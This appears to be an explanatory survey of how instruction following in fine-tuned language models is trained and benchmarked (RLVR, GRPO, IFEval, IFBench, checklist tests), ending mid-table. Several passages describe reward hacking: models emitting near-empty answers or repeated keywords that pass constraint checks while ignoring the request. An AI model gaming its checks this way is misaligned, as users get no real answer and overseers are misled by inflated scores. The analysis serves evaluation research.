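# How instruction following is measured in fine-tuned language models, and how training for several goals affects it

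## Requests, constraints and the stages of fine-tuning

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out a user's task while meeting the conditions the user sets. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that it answers users. To measure instruction following, researchers either run a program that checks whether a response meets the stated conditions, or ask people or other models to rate the response. The two methods can give different results, and much recent research is about whether a model that scores higher on the program's checks also gives better answers.

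Take the prompt "Explain photosynthesis in under 100 words, as three bullet points, using the word 'chlorophyll' exactly twice." The request is the part that sets the task, explaining photosynthesis. The constraints are the conditions on the answer: its length, its format and its use of one word. A model might give a sound explanation that breaks a constraint:

> - Plants take in carbon dioxide through their leaves and water through their roots.
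> - Chlorophyll, the green pigment in leaves, absorbs sunlight, and that energy splits the water and releases oxygen.
> - The plant then uses the captured energy to build sugar from the carbon dioxide.

This one-mention answer uses the keyword once. An empty answer can meet all three constraints:

> - Chlorophyll.
> - Chlorophyll.
> - Done.

A full answer meets them and explains the process as well:

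Plants take in carbon dioxide through their leaves and water through their roots. Chlorophyll, the green pigment in leaves, absorbs sunlight, and that energy splits the water and releases oxygen. The plant also uses the energy to build sugar from the carbon dioxide.

A short program, called a verifier, can check each of the three constraints by counting words, bullets or uses of the keyword. It returns 1 if the response meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. A constraint that can be checked this way is a verifiable constraint. Constraint satisfaction is the share of prompts, or of constraints, for which the response passes. Other constraints, such as "make it suitable for a ten-year-old", are called judged constraints because they need a reader to assess them. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark of document-drafting tasks, uses both types. Its judged constraints cover what each section of a document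 must contain, and a language model scores them. Response quality is how well the response answers the request. A judge model, which is a language model that grades the output of other models, usually rates it on a scale.

Released models do produce empty answers like this. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request, first alone and then with the constraint that the response contain exactly five numbers. Three judge models gave the unconstrained answer an average quality score of 9.33 on a scale from 1 to 10. With the constraint, the whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. Yoon and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often.

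A high constraint score beside a low quality score can come from the model, the prompt or both, because some prompts include constraints that make a good answer difficult or impossible. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for a tiramisu recipe with no repeated words, a constraint that probably rules out a usable recipe. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, excludes a constraint that accepts only a fixed list of 27 European capitals in a fixed order, because no response could pass that check and also answer the user.

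### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most computation. It adjusts the model's parameters over trillions of tokens of text to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this objective gives every token the same weight, whatever its quality. The resulting model continues text, so it might well follow the photosynthesis prompt with more exam questions.

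Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same objective as pretraining but different data. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses. If the examples obey their constraints, the model learns to do so to some extent, but the objective has no separate term for obeying constraints. SFT also doesn't show the model worse responses to avoid.

Training on preferences supplies that contrast. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains directly on pairs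 of a preferred and a rejected response, with the loss

loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred − log-ratio of rejected])

The log-ratio of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected response to the preferred one.

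What a model learns from DPO depends on how developers choose the preferred and rejected responses. A person would surely prefer the one-mention answer to the empty one. But in one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues used verifiers to choose pairs in which the preferred response met every constraint and the rejected response broke at least one. That rule could favor the empty answer over the one-mention answer.

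Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly documented models trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. In the RLVR stage, a program replaces the reward model. A response earns a fixed reward (10 in their runs) if it passes the program's check and nothing if it fails. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known solution, and for a prompt with constraints, it runs the verifier. The difference is important for instruction following. The maths check covers the request, because the request is for the right answer, but the checks on the photosynthesis prompt cover only the constraints.

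### The verifier reward and the GRPO advantage

When a prompt carries several constraints, a common reward is the mean of the checks. Yoon and colleagues write it, for n constraints with verifier results v₁ to vₙ, as

r = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The one-mention answer passes two checks of three and earns 0.67. The empty answer and the full answer both earn 1.

The training algorithm has to turn these rewards into changes in the model. Many RLVR runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect, and that network is typically about as large as the language model. GRPO saves this cost by sampling a group of responses to the same prompt and using their average reward as the yardstick. The advantage of response i is

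Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes a response's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the group consists of the three responses above and an accurate 150-word essay that has no bullets and uses "chlorophyll" twice. The group's rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.276.

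| Response | Checks passed | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-mention answer | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.30 |
| Empty answer | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.90 |
| Full answer | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.90 |
| Essay | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.42 | −1.51 |

The empty three-word answer and the full answer get the same advantage, and training makes both of the other explanations less likely. The original GRPO formula also divides by the number of tokens in the response, so each token of the three-word answer is reinforced more strongly than each token of the full one. The arithmetic is correct, but the reward contains no information about photosynthesis, and the algorithm has no other source for it.

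The figures in the table use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the group size. Dividing by one less than the group size would shrink 0.90 to 0.78, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among those that affect the estimate. Implementations also add a small constant to the denominator, because the standard deviation is zero when all rewards in a group are identical. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

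Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts on which responses differ little. If three responses pass every check and the fourth misses one of three, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, a harsher penalty than the essay received for missing two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this bias and notes that some researchers drop the division, although doing so puts less weight on hard prompts that only a few responses solve.

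### The penalty for drift

Most of these methods also charge the model for moving away from where it started. The usual objective is

reward − β × KL(model in training, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is estimated by sampling responses from the model in training and averaging the log-ratio of that model's probability for each response to the starting model's. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely have written. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without some restraint the model being trained can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *DeepSeekMath* puts the penalty directly into the training loss rather than the reward,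 for the same purpose.

Suppose the starting model would write the empty answer once in 10,000 tries and the trained model writes it half the time. The log-ratio is log 5,000, or about 8.5. The penalty is then 0.17 with β at 0.02, and less than 0.01 with β at 0.001, the value Yoon and colleagues used. Either way, it is smaller than the reward of 1 for the empty answer. The penalty measures distance from the starting model, not whether a response explains anything, so it can slow a slide toward empty answers but cannot rule them out.

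Lambert and colleagues varied β and found that a weaker penalty let the model drift further, and that more drift typically went with lower average scores across all their tests. Values of β from different projects are hard to compare, since the reward for a passing response is 10 in one and 1 in another. Pyatkin and colleagues removed the penalty by setting β to zero when they trained directly from pretrained models with a reasoning format.

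### Three senses of multi-objective training

Researchers use "multi-objective" for training arrangements in which goals compete in different places.

Developers may give one response several rewards. A simple case is the mean of three checks, and Pyatkin and colleagues allow a separate weight for each check. A more ambitious version adds a reward for quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracts 8,887 verifiable constraints from about 5,000 prompts and checks them with code. Other rewards cover meaning and overall quality, and some of these use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for one prompt.

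The weights in such a sum determine which answers training favours. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to each of the three real explanations of photosynthesis and 0 to the empty answer. With equal weight on checks and quality, the empty answer scores 0.50 against a group mean of 0.71, and training pushes the model away from it. With only a tenth of the weight on quality, it scores 0.90 against a mean of 0.74, and training favours it.

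A second arrangement is to mix several tasks in one training run, where each prompt has its own check. For RLVR, Lambert and colleagues combined 14,973 maths problems with 14,973 prompts that contain constraints. No response has to satisfy both a maths check and a constraint check, so the goals affect each other only through the model's parameters. An update that improves responses to one kind of prompt may improve or worsen responses to the other.

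Developers can also train for goals in successive stages, but a later stage may undo part of an earlier one. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, describes training that combined stages with a mixture. The developers first ran RLVR on maths and constraint prompts together. The 13-billion-parameter model came out weaker at maths than an earlier development version, so they ran two more rounds, one on each of two sets of maths problems. A claim that training for several goals helped or harmed instruction following is hard to interpret without knowing how the training was arranged.

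### InstructGPT

OpenAI faced most of these problems with its InstructGPT models before anyone used the term RLVR. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for SFT and ranked four to nine model responses per prompt to train a reward model. The researchers then used PPO to optimise the language model against that reward model, with a KL penalty.

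The main measure of success was human preference. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They also recorded separately whether each response failed to follow the correct task and whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both. The two can evidently improve together when the reward comes from people reading the whole answer, although GPT-3 was a weak baseline because it had no instruction training.

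The gains had a cost elsewhere. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) calls it an "alignment tax": after reinforcement learning on customers' prompts, the models did worse on several academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the loss by mixing pretraining updates into the PPO updates, so that the model went on predicting ordinary text while it learned from the reward. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

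| Test | GPT-3 | After PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with reference answers. The recovery looks nearly complete here, but it was much weaker on some tests without worked examples. On DROP without such examples, the score fell from 27.53 to 13.08, and the pretraining updates raised it only to 15.23. The model trained with SFT alone scored 15.79, so reinforcement learning does not account for the whole drop.

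Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, strengthening the KL penalty. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its default. The declines on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty acts only on responses to the training prompts, whereas the pretraining updates train the model's wider abilities directly.

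They noticed that the model performed worse when an instruction contained several constraints at once, as in "list 10 movies made in the 1930's set in France", or when a single constraint was hard in itself, such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences. They reported this from their own use of the model and gave no figures. The labelling form had a single box for constraints, however many the prompt contained.

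## Tests scored by programs

Tests scored by programs check each constraint in a prompt with its own verifier, whereas OpenAI's labelers had one box to tick for all of them. Because programs do the scoring, it costs almost nothing and the same response always gets the same score. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known of these tests, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They argued that human raters are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a judge model's scores depend on how good the judge is. They therefore included only constraints that a program can verify, and left out those with an unclear standard, such as "write with a funny tone".

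### The IFEval prompts

IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints. The constraints come from 25 types in nine groups:

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word N times |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in one language |
| Length | 4 | Answer with at least, around or at most N words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly N bullet points |
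| Combination | 2 | Give two different responses, separated by six asterisks |
| Letter case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues used a language model to find illogical prompts, which they removed. Constraints added at random to a request can conflict, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words. They also used the language model to reword the remaining prompts, because with one fixed wording per constraint, it would be hard to tell whether a model had learned the constraint or just the phrase. They then checked and edited every prompt by hand. In one of the finished prompts, the user asks for a funny name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering.

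### Strict and loose scores

IFEval turns the verifiers' results into two accuracies. ("Instruction" is IFEval's word for a constraint.)

prompt-level accuracy = prompts with every constraint met / all prompts

instruction-level accuracy = constraints met / all constraints

Both are strict scores if the verifier runs on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Strict scoring produces some false negatives, which are failures that a reader would count as passes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts part of that sentence in bold, it adds asterisks, and the program no longer finds the exact string. To catch such cases, they also compute a loose score from edited copies of the response:

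loose(response, constraint) = 1 if at least one copy passes the verifier, and 0 otherwise

The first edit removes the asterisks that mark bold and italic text. The second deletes the first line, which may be an opener such as "Sure, here it is:", and the third deletes the last line, which may be a sign-off such as "Hope it helps." Applying every combination of the three edits gives eight versions, including the unedited original.

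Here are four invented responses, scored both ways:

| Constraints | Response | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with "P.S. I do like the cake" | Ends with those words, partly in bold | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Under 100 words; three bullets; "chlorophyll" exactly twice | The one-mention answer on photosynthesis | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| At most 50 words | 70 words, with 30 of them in the first line | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
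| All lowercase; no commas | Meets both | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Under strict scoring, four of the seven constraints pass (57%), but only one of the four prompts does (25%). Under loose scoring, six constraints (86%) and three prompts (75%) pass. The email deserves to pass, but the 70-word answer doesn't, because the user still receives all 70 words. Zhou and colleagues warn of such false positives and treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

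Under loose scoring, each constraint needs only one version of the response that meets it, so a prompt can pass when no single version meets all of its constraints. Suppose a response to the photosynthesis prompt has three one-line bullets and uses "chlorophyll" once in each. The full response has the right number of bullets but one mention too many. Removing the last line leaves two mentions but only two bullets. The prompt still passes, because the full response meets the bullet constraint and the shortened version meets the word constraint.

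On real responses the two methods differ much less than in the invented batch. These are the first published results, in percent, from responses that Zhou and colleagues collected in 2023:

| Accuracy | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level strict | 76.89 | 43.07 |
| Prompt-level loose | 79.30 | 46.95 |
| Instruction-level strict | 83.57 | 55.76 |
| Instruction-level loose | 85.37 | 59.11 |

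IFEval gives GPT-4 four accuracy scores, the highest more than eight points above the lowest, and a developer could truthfully report any of them. Liquid AI, which makes small models, reports the mean of the four scores for its LFM2.5 models. GPT-4 would score 81.28 by that method.

The prompt-level score is lower because missing one constraint fails the whole prompt. If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, its chance of passing a prompt with k constraints is 0.9ᵏ, which is 81% for two constraints and about 73% for three. To pass 90% of three-constraint prompts, the model would have to meet each constraint about 96.5% of the time.

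In practice, failures may not be independent. The model would pass 90% of the prompts if it always failed all three constraints together, but 70% if it never failed more than one constraint in a prompt. Prompt-level scores from different tests are not directly comparable because they can depend on how many constraints each prompt contains.

### IFBench and unfamiliar constraints

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that many models had learned its 25 constraint types and little else. Developers had trained for the test. The technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes training data that combines synthetic requests with constraints from IFEval's list.

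IFBench, the test that Pyatkin and colleagues built in response, has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types, none of them from IFEval. Most of the requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers used only conversations that WildChat's creators had not released. A model could therefore have met neither the requests nor the constraints in training. Annotators checked that each constraint made sense with its request, and a prompt has at most two constraints. The types fall into seven categories:

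| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 | Include exactly N numbers |
| Ratio | 5 | Keep a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions |
| Words | 13 | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet |
| Sentence | 3 | Make each sentence exactly N words longer than the last |
| Format | 14 | Nest brackets at least five levels deep |
| Custom | 11 | Count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7 |
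| Copy | 3 | Copy the words between two given positions |

These categories differ in how the constraint relates to the request. In the custom category the two are often the same, so a model that prints 14, 21, 28, 35, 42 and 49 has done everything the user wanted. In the copy category the constraint replaces the request. One copy constraint is "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", and another requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not answer it. Most of the other types keep the request and add a condition, such as the requirement to include exactly five numbers that produced DeepSeek V4 Pro's "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The overall IFBench score averages all of these types together.

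Models scored far lower on the new test, IFBench, than on IFEval. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench, and leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfit to IFEval, learning its types of constraints without learning to follow constraints in general.

The gap alone doesn't establish this, because IFBench is also harder. Its authors chose challenging constraints on purpose, and a model that had never seen either test would probably find ten palindromes more difficult than a postscript. The ranking of models is better evidence. A harder test should lower everyone's score but leave the order roughly as it was. Before any of the researchers' own training, however, a DPO-trained version of Tülu 3 8B led Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval by 81.1 to 74.7 and trailed it on IFBench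 by 25.2 to 31.3. Liquid AI's comparison of small models also fits the overfitting explanation:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 86.23 | 47.33 |
| Granite 4.0-1B | 79.61 | 21.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.68 | 21.33 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.25 | 20.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.37 | 15.93 |

Granite leads Gemma by 16 points on IFEval but by only half a point on IFBench. Another possible reason for the smaller gap is that IFBench contains a few constraints that nearly any model can meet and many that no small model can, so weak models all score near 20.

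An experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues gives more direct evidence that some of what a model learns is tied to particular numbers, even within a single type of constraint. They trained one model on constraints whose numbers never appeared in IFEval, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when IFEval used 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the same constraints with IFEval's numbers.

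### How far the two tests still separate models

The top scores on IFEval are now close to the maximum. LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, which collects published scores, quotes model cards from November 2026 in which Liquid AI reports 96.66 for LFM3-1.7B and the Indian company Sarvam reports 96.5 for Sarvam-105B-1711. Judging by their names, the Sarvam model has about 60 times as many parameters, yet the scores differ by less than one prompt out of 541. The scores may also measure different things. Sarvam reports strict prompt-level accuracy averaged over four samples, whereas Liquid AI may have kept the four-way mean it used for LFM2.5, which tends to be higher. IFEval can still separate weaker models, as the 34-point spread among Liquid AI's small models shows, but it can no longer rank strong ones.

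Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests models, runs 294 single-turn IFBench questions five times each and reports loose prompt-level accuracy. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led the company's *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%.

Whether IFBench is also saturated depends on the models compared. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), which created the test, published an article saying that it was not, with supporting comments from a member of Artificial Analysis's staff. Grok 4.20 then scored 82.9%, GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its Intelligence Index, a combined score of general ability, saying that the test no longer distinguished frontier models well enough.

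IFBench scores are spread over more than 20 points, so the test is hardly saturated in the usual sense. The differences did not follow general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 was three points behind GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index but at least 17 behind on IFBench. The top score rose only from 82.9% in May to 83.3% in November, which still means failing about 49 of the 294 questions on a typical run. Some of those questions may be too hard or badly specified. The staff member quoted by Ai2 offered another explanation, that most developers put less effort into complex constraints than into coding and tool use, where gains carry over to other tasks.

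Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models as its only dedicated test of instruction following. It scores responses only with the benchmark's official checking code, so no judge model rates whether a response answered the WildChat user's request. Its instruction-following rankings therefore reflect only whether models satisfy the constraints.

### IFEval++ and small changes of wording

A model can pass an IFEval prompt and fail a nearly identical one. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (ACL 2026), Dong, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. In a pilot on word limits, they turned 48 IFEval prompts into 10,944 variants and gave them to Qwen3-8B. The variants asked for "at least", "at most" or "around" a given number of words, using every multiple of ten from 50 to 800. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" was enough to make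 many cases fail, even though any answer that meets the first limit also meets the second.

For the full test, IFEval++, Dong and colleagues had a language model write nine "cousin prompts" for each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the original, and three add a constraint as a distraction, which the program does not score. The other three change the constraint's value, or change the task if the constraint has no value. For example, a request for a blog post of at least 400 words on sleeping well might have its length changed to "around 450 words", or it might keep the 400-word minimum and gain an instruction to separate paragraphs with a blank line. A second model screened the cousin prompts for faults. In a trial, it caught 898 of 900 prompts that contained deliberate errors.

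For each group of k prompts, the metric is

reliable@k = 1 if the responses to all k prompts pass, and 0 otherwise

The score is the average over the 541 groups. With k = 1, which means the original prompt alone, it is ordinary IFEval accuracy. With k = 10 it covers the original and all nine cousins. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, including these:

| Model | IFEval accuracy | reliable@10 | Relative drop |
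|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-IT-27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 61.6 | 27.9 | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8% |

The largest drop, 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, is the share of the model's IFEval passes that came with a failure on at least one of the nine cousin prompts, since any group that passes all ten prompts also passes the original. It doesn't mean that a small change of wording cuts the model's pass rate by 61.8%. Some drop is bound to occur when a model has to pass ten prompts instead of one. If GPT-5 passed each prompt with an independent probability of 95.9%, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual rate is higher, at 78.4%, which means that its failures cluster in certain groups.

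The drop is still a real weakness. By default, Dong and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token at every step, so most of the inconsistency should come from the prompts rather than chance. The drop also varies between models with similar IFEval scores. Among the 26 open models, Gemma-3-IT-27B ranks 17th on IFEval and 7th on reliable@10. IFEval accuracy therefore doesn't measure this inconsistency, which a user would notice.

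When the three kinds of change are scored separately, GPT-5 does worst with added distracting constraints. It passes all four prompts in 90.4% of groups made up of the original and three rewordings. That falls to 88.7% when the cousins change the constraint or the task, and to 86.5% when they add a distracting constraint. The program checks only the original constraints, so the added one seems to make the model slightly worse at following instructions it could already follow.

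Dong and colleagues also found that some of IFEval's original prompts were flawed or ambiguous, and they corrected these before testing. The flaws in the uncorrected version may prevent a model from getting a perfect score, however well it follows instructions.

### Inverse IFEval and the habits of fine-tuning

People who write example responses for SFT tend to follow the same conventions, giving correct answers, formatting them readably and commenting their code. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can drop such habits when a user tells it to. Its eight types of instruction include requests for code without comments, deliberately wrong answers and text with intentional flaws, as well as instructions that change partway through. One instruction is to give advice on several aspects of a problem without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. The test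 has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese.

Despite its name, Inverse IFEval uses judge models for grading, because programs could check for comments or bullet points but not for most of the other instruction types. Zhang and colleagues chose a judge for each type and refined its prompt until the judges' accuracy against scores verified by human experts rose from 88% to 98%.

OpenAI's o3 had the best English score, 75.66. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better. For example, the "thinking" version of Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 54.22 in English, while the version that answers directly scored 40.28. The direct version ranked fifth among the models compared on IFEval but at least eight places lower on Inverse IFEval.

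Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to "cognitive inertia", meaning habits that models acquire in SFT. The evidence for this cause is indirect. They did not compare models before and after SFT, and models that reason at length have also been fine-tuned. The change in rank may also be partly due to the switch from scoring by programs to scoring by judges.

The scores also don't seem to reflect one general ability. GPT-OSS-120B scored 84.96 on code without comments but 32.62 on deliberately incorrect answers, and GPT-4.1 had a similar gap. Developers usually try to stop their models from stating falsehoods, so a low score on deliberately incorrect answers may mean that this training worked. Zhang and colleagues say that the instructions need not be useful in practice and compare them to questions in an IQ test.

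### What the checks leave out

One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, and asks for the name, location and year in fewer than 487 words. Zhou and colleagues print a response that gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program checks only the word count, so a response under the limit would pass even if it named the wrong person or left out the year.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example of a model trained too hard on constraints. The prompt asks what price cut would maximise a flower shop's daily profit. It also requires at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several unrelated words, including "shoulder" and "interview". The model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, and did not attempt the problem.

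A program could easily check for those two numbers, so in this case the omission comes from the test's design. No program can check the content of a blog post about sleep or an explanation of photosynthesis, so that takes a person, a judge model or a rubric.

A verifier also does not measure how badly an answer fails. If the limit is 100 words, answers of 101 and 1,000 words both fail, although few users would mind one extra word. It also does not check whether the model met a constraint in a sensible way, so a required keyword counts the same in a useful sentence as in a list at the end of the answer.

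These omissions matter because the link between obeying constraints and answering well varies from model to model. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate IFBench responses from four released models or model families, showing it each prompt without the constraint. Constraint accuracy and the ratings agreed best for Tülu 3 70B. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had the most negative correlation of the four, which the researchers took as a sign that it prioritizes the constraint over the request. Constraints that make it hard to answer well, like the one on the tiramisu recipe, could explain part of the negative correlation.

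## Tests scored with checklists and judge models

A checklist can test whether a response does the requested task, which the programs behind IFEval and IFBench do not check. The checklist is a set of yes/no questions drawn from the prompt, some about the task and others about constraints, and a judge model answers each one about the response. *InFoBench* (2024) applies this method to 500 instructions, with 2,250 questions in total. One instruction asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. Suitable questions would be whether the response is a questionnaire and whether it would help a guest write a review.

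On the photosynthesis prompt, the empty answer passes all three verifiers and the one-mention answer passes two. Suppose a checklist adds three questions about the explanation: whether it names carbon dioxide and water as inputs, whether it says that light supplies the energy, and whether it names sugar as a product. The one-mention answer then scores 5 of 6 and the empty answer 3 of 6. If the only added question is "Does it explain photosynthesis?", both answers score 3 of 4. The better answer scores higher only if enough of the checklist's questions are about the requested content.

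### From answers to a score

InFoBench pools the questions from all its prompts into a score called the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

DRFR = questions with the answer "yes" / all questions

When a test pools the criteria from all its prompts, prompts with long checklists count for more. *CFBench* (2024), a test of 1,000 Chinese prompts, instead calculates the share of constraints met in each prompt and averages those shares. It also reports the share of prompts in which the response meets every constraint. A model that meets both criteria of one prompt and four of the eight criteria of another scores 60% by pooling, 75% by averaging the two prompts, and 50% if only complete successes count.

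CFBench's third score separates primary requirements from secondary ones. A response that meets every primary requirement gets 0.5 plus half the share of secondary requirements it meets. It passes if the total is above 0.8, which means meeting more than 60% of the secondary requirements. The researchers based the threshold on user feedback. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 87.0% by constraint, 63.4% by complete prompt and 71.8% by priority, all on the same responses. *TOWER* (2024) uses a language model to arrange InFoBench's questions in a tree, which determines how much each question counts.

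### FollowBench and the number of constraints

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) varies the number of constraints in an instruction. Each series starts with a plain request and adds one constraint per level, up to five. For example, a request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1, and for five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2. Most series stay within one category, such as content, style or format. In the "situation" category, each level adds background that should change the advice, such as a small child at home. The test has 820 instructions.

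For m instructions at level n, each with n constraints, two of the scores are

hard satisfaction rate = instructions with all n constraints met / m

soft satisfaction rate = constraints met / (m × n)

These correspond to IFEval's prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy. The third score, Consistent Satisfaction Levels, is the number of levels in a row, counting from level 1, at which the model meets every constraint. The published figure is an average over all the series. Here is an invented result for one series:

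| Level | Constraints met | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 0 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 |

The consecutive-level score is 2 because the count stops at the first failure, at level 3, and excludes the later success at level 4. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 averaged about three consecutive levels, more than any open model in the comparison.

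All 13 models did worse at higher levels. That alone doesn't show constraints interfere with each other, because the hard satisfaction rate, like IFEval's prompt-level accuracy, tends to fall as prompts gain constraints.

Researchers still use FollowBench, though its results for strong models can be odd. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a hard satisfaction rate of 70.4% for GPT-4o, from 2024, and 68.9% for the much newer Claude Opus 4.7. On IFEval, the newer model leads by 89.1 to 84.8. Flawed prompts or judge errors could easily account for the 1.5-point reversal on FollowBench.

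### ComplexBench and dependent constraints

Real instructions often link constraints, but an average treats them as separate. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces ComplexBench, a test built around these links, with 1,150 instructions that combine constraints in several ways. Some constraints apply together. In a chain, the model does several tasks in order, and a later task may use the result of an earlier one. In a selection, a condition decides which branch the model should follow, such as describing a painting in English if it contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. Chains and selections can nest inside each other. Wen and colleagues sampled 600 instructions from a chat service with over a million daily users and found selections and nested structures mainly in instructions from businesses.

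A yes/no question covers each constraint and each link. If the answer to one question is no, the questions that depend on it fail too. Take this invented instruction from a shop:

> Say whether the comment below is positive or negative. If it is positive, thank the customer. If it is negative, name the cause and then write a polite reply of under 40 words. In the reply, offer a refund if the cause is the product; otherwise, offer free delivery on the next order.
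>
> Comment: "Good kettle, but it came two weeks late and I won't order again."

A model answers that the comment is negative and that the cause is a faulty kettle. Its reply is "We are sorry about your kettle and will refund you in full."

| Question | Depends on | Answer taken alone | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it call the comment negative? | – | Yes | 1 |
| 2. Does it name late delivery as the cause? | 1 | No | 0 |
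| 3. Does the reply offer free delivery? | 2 | No | 0 |
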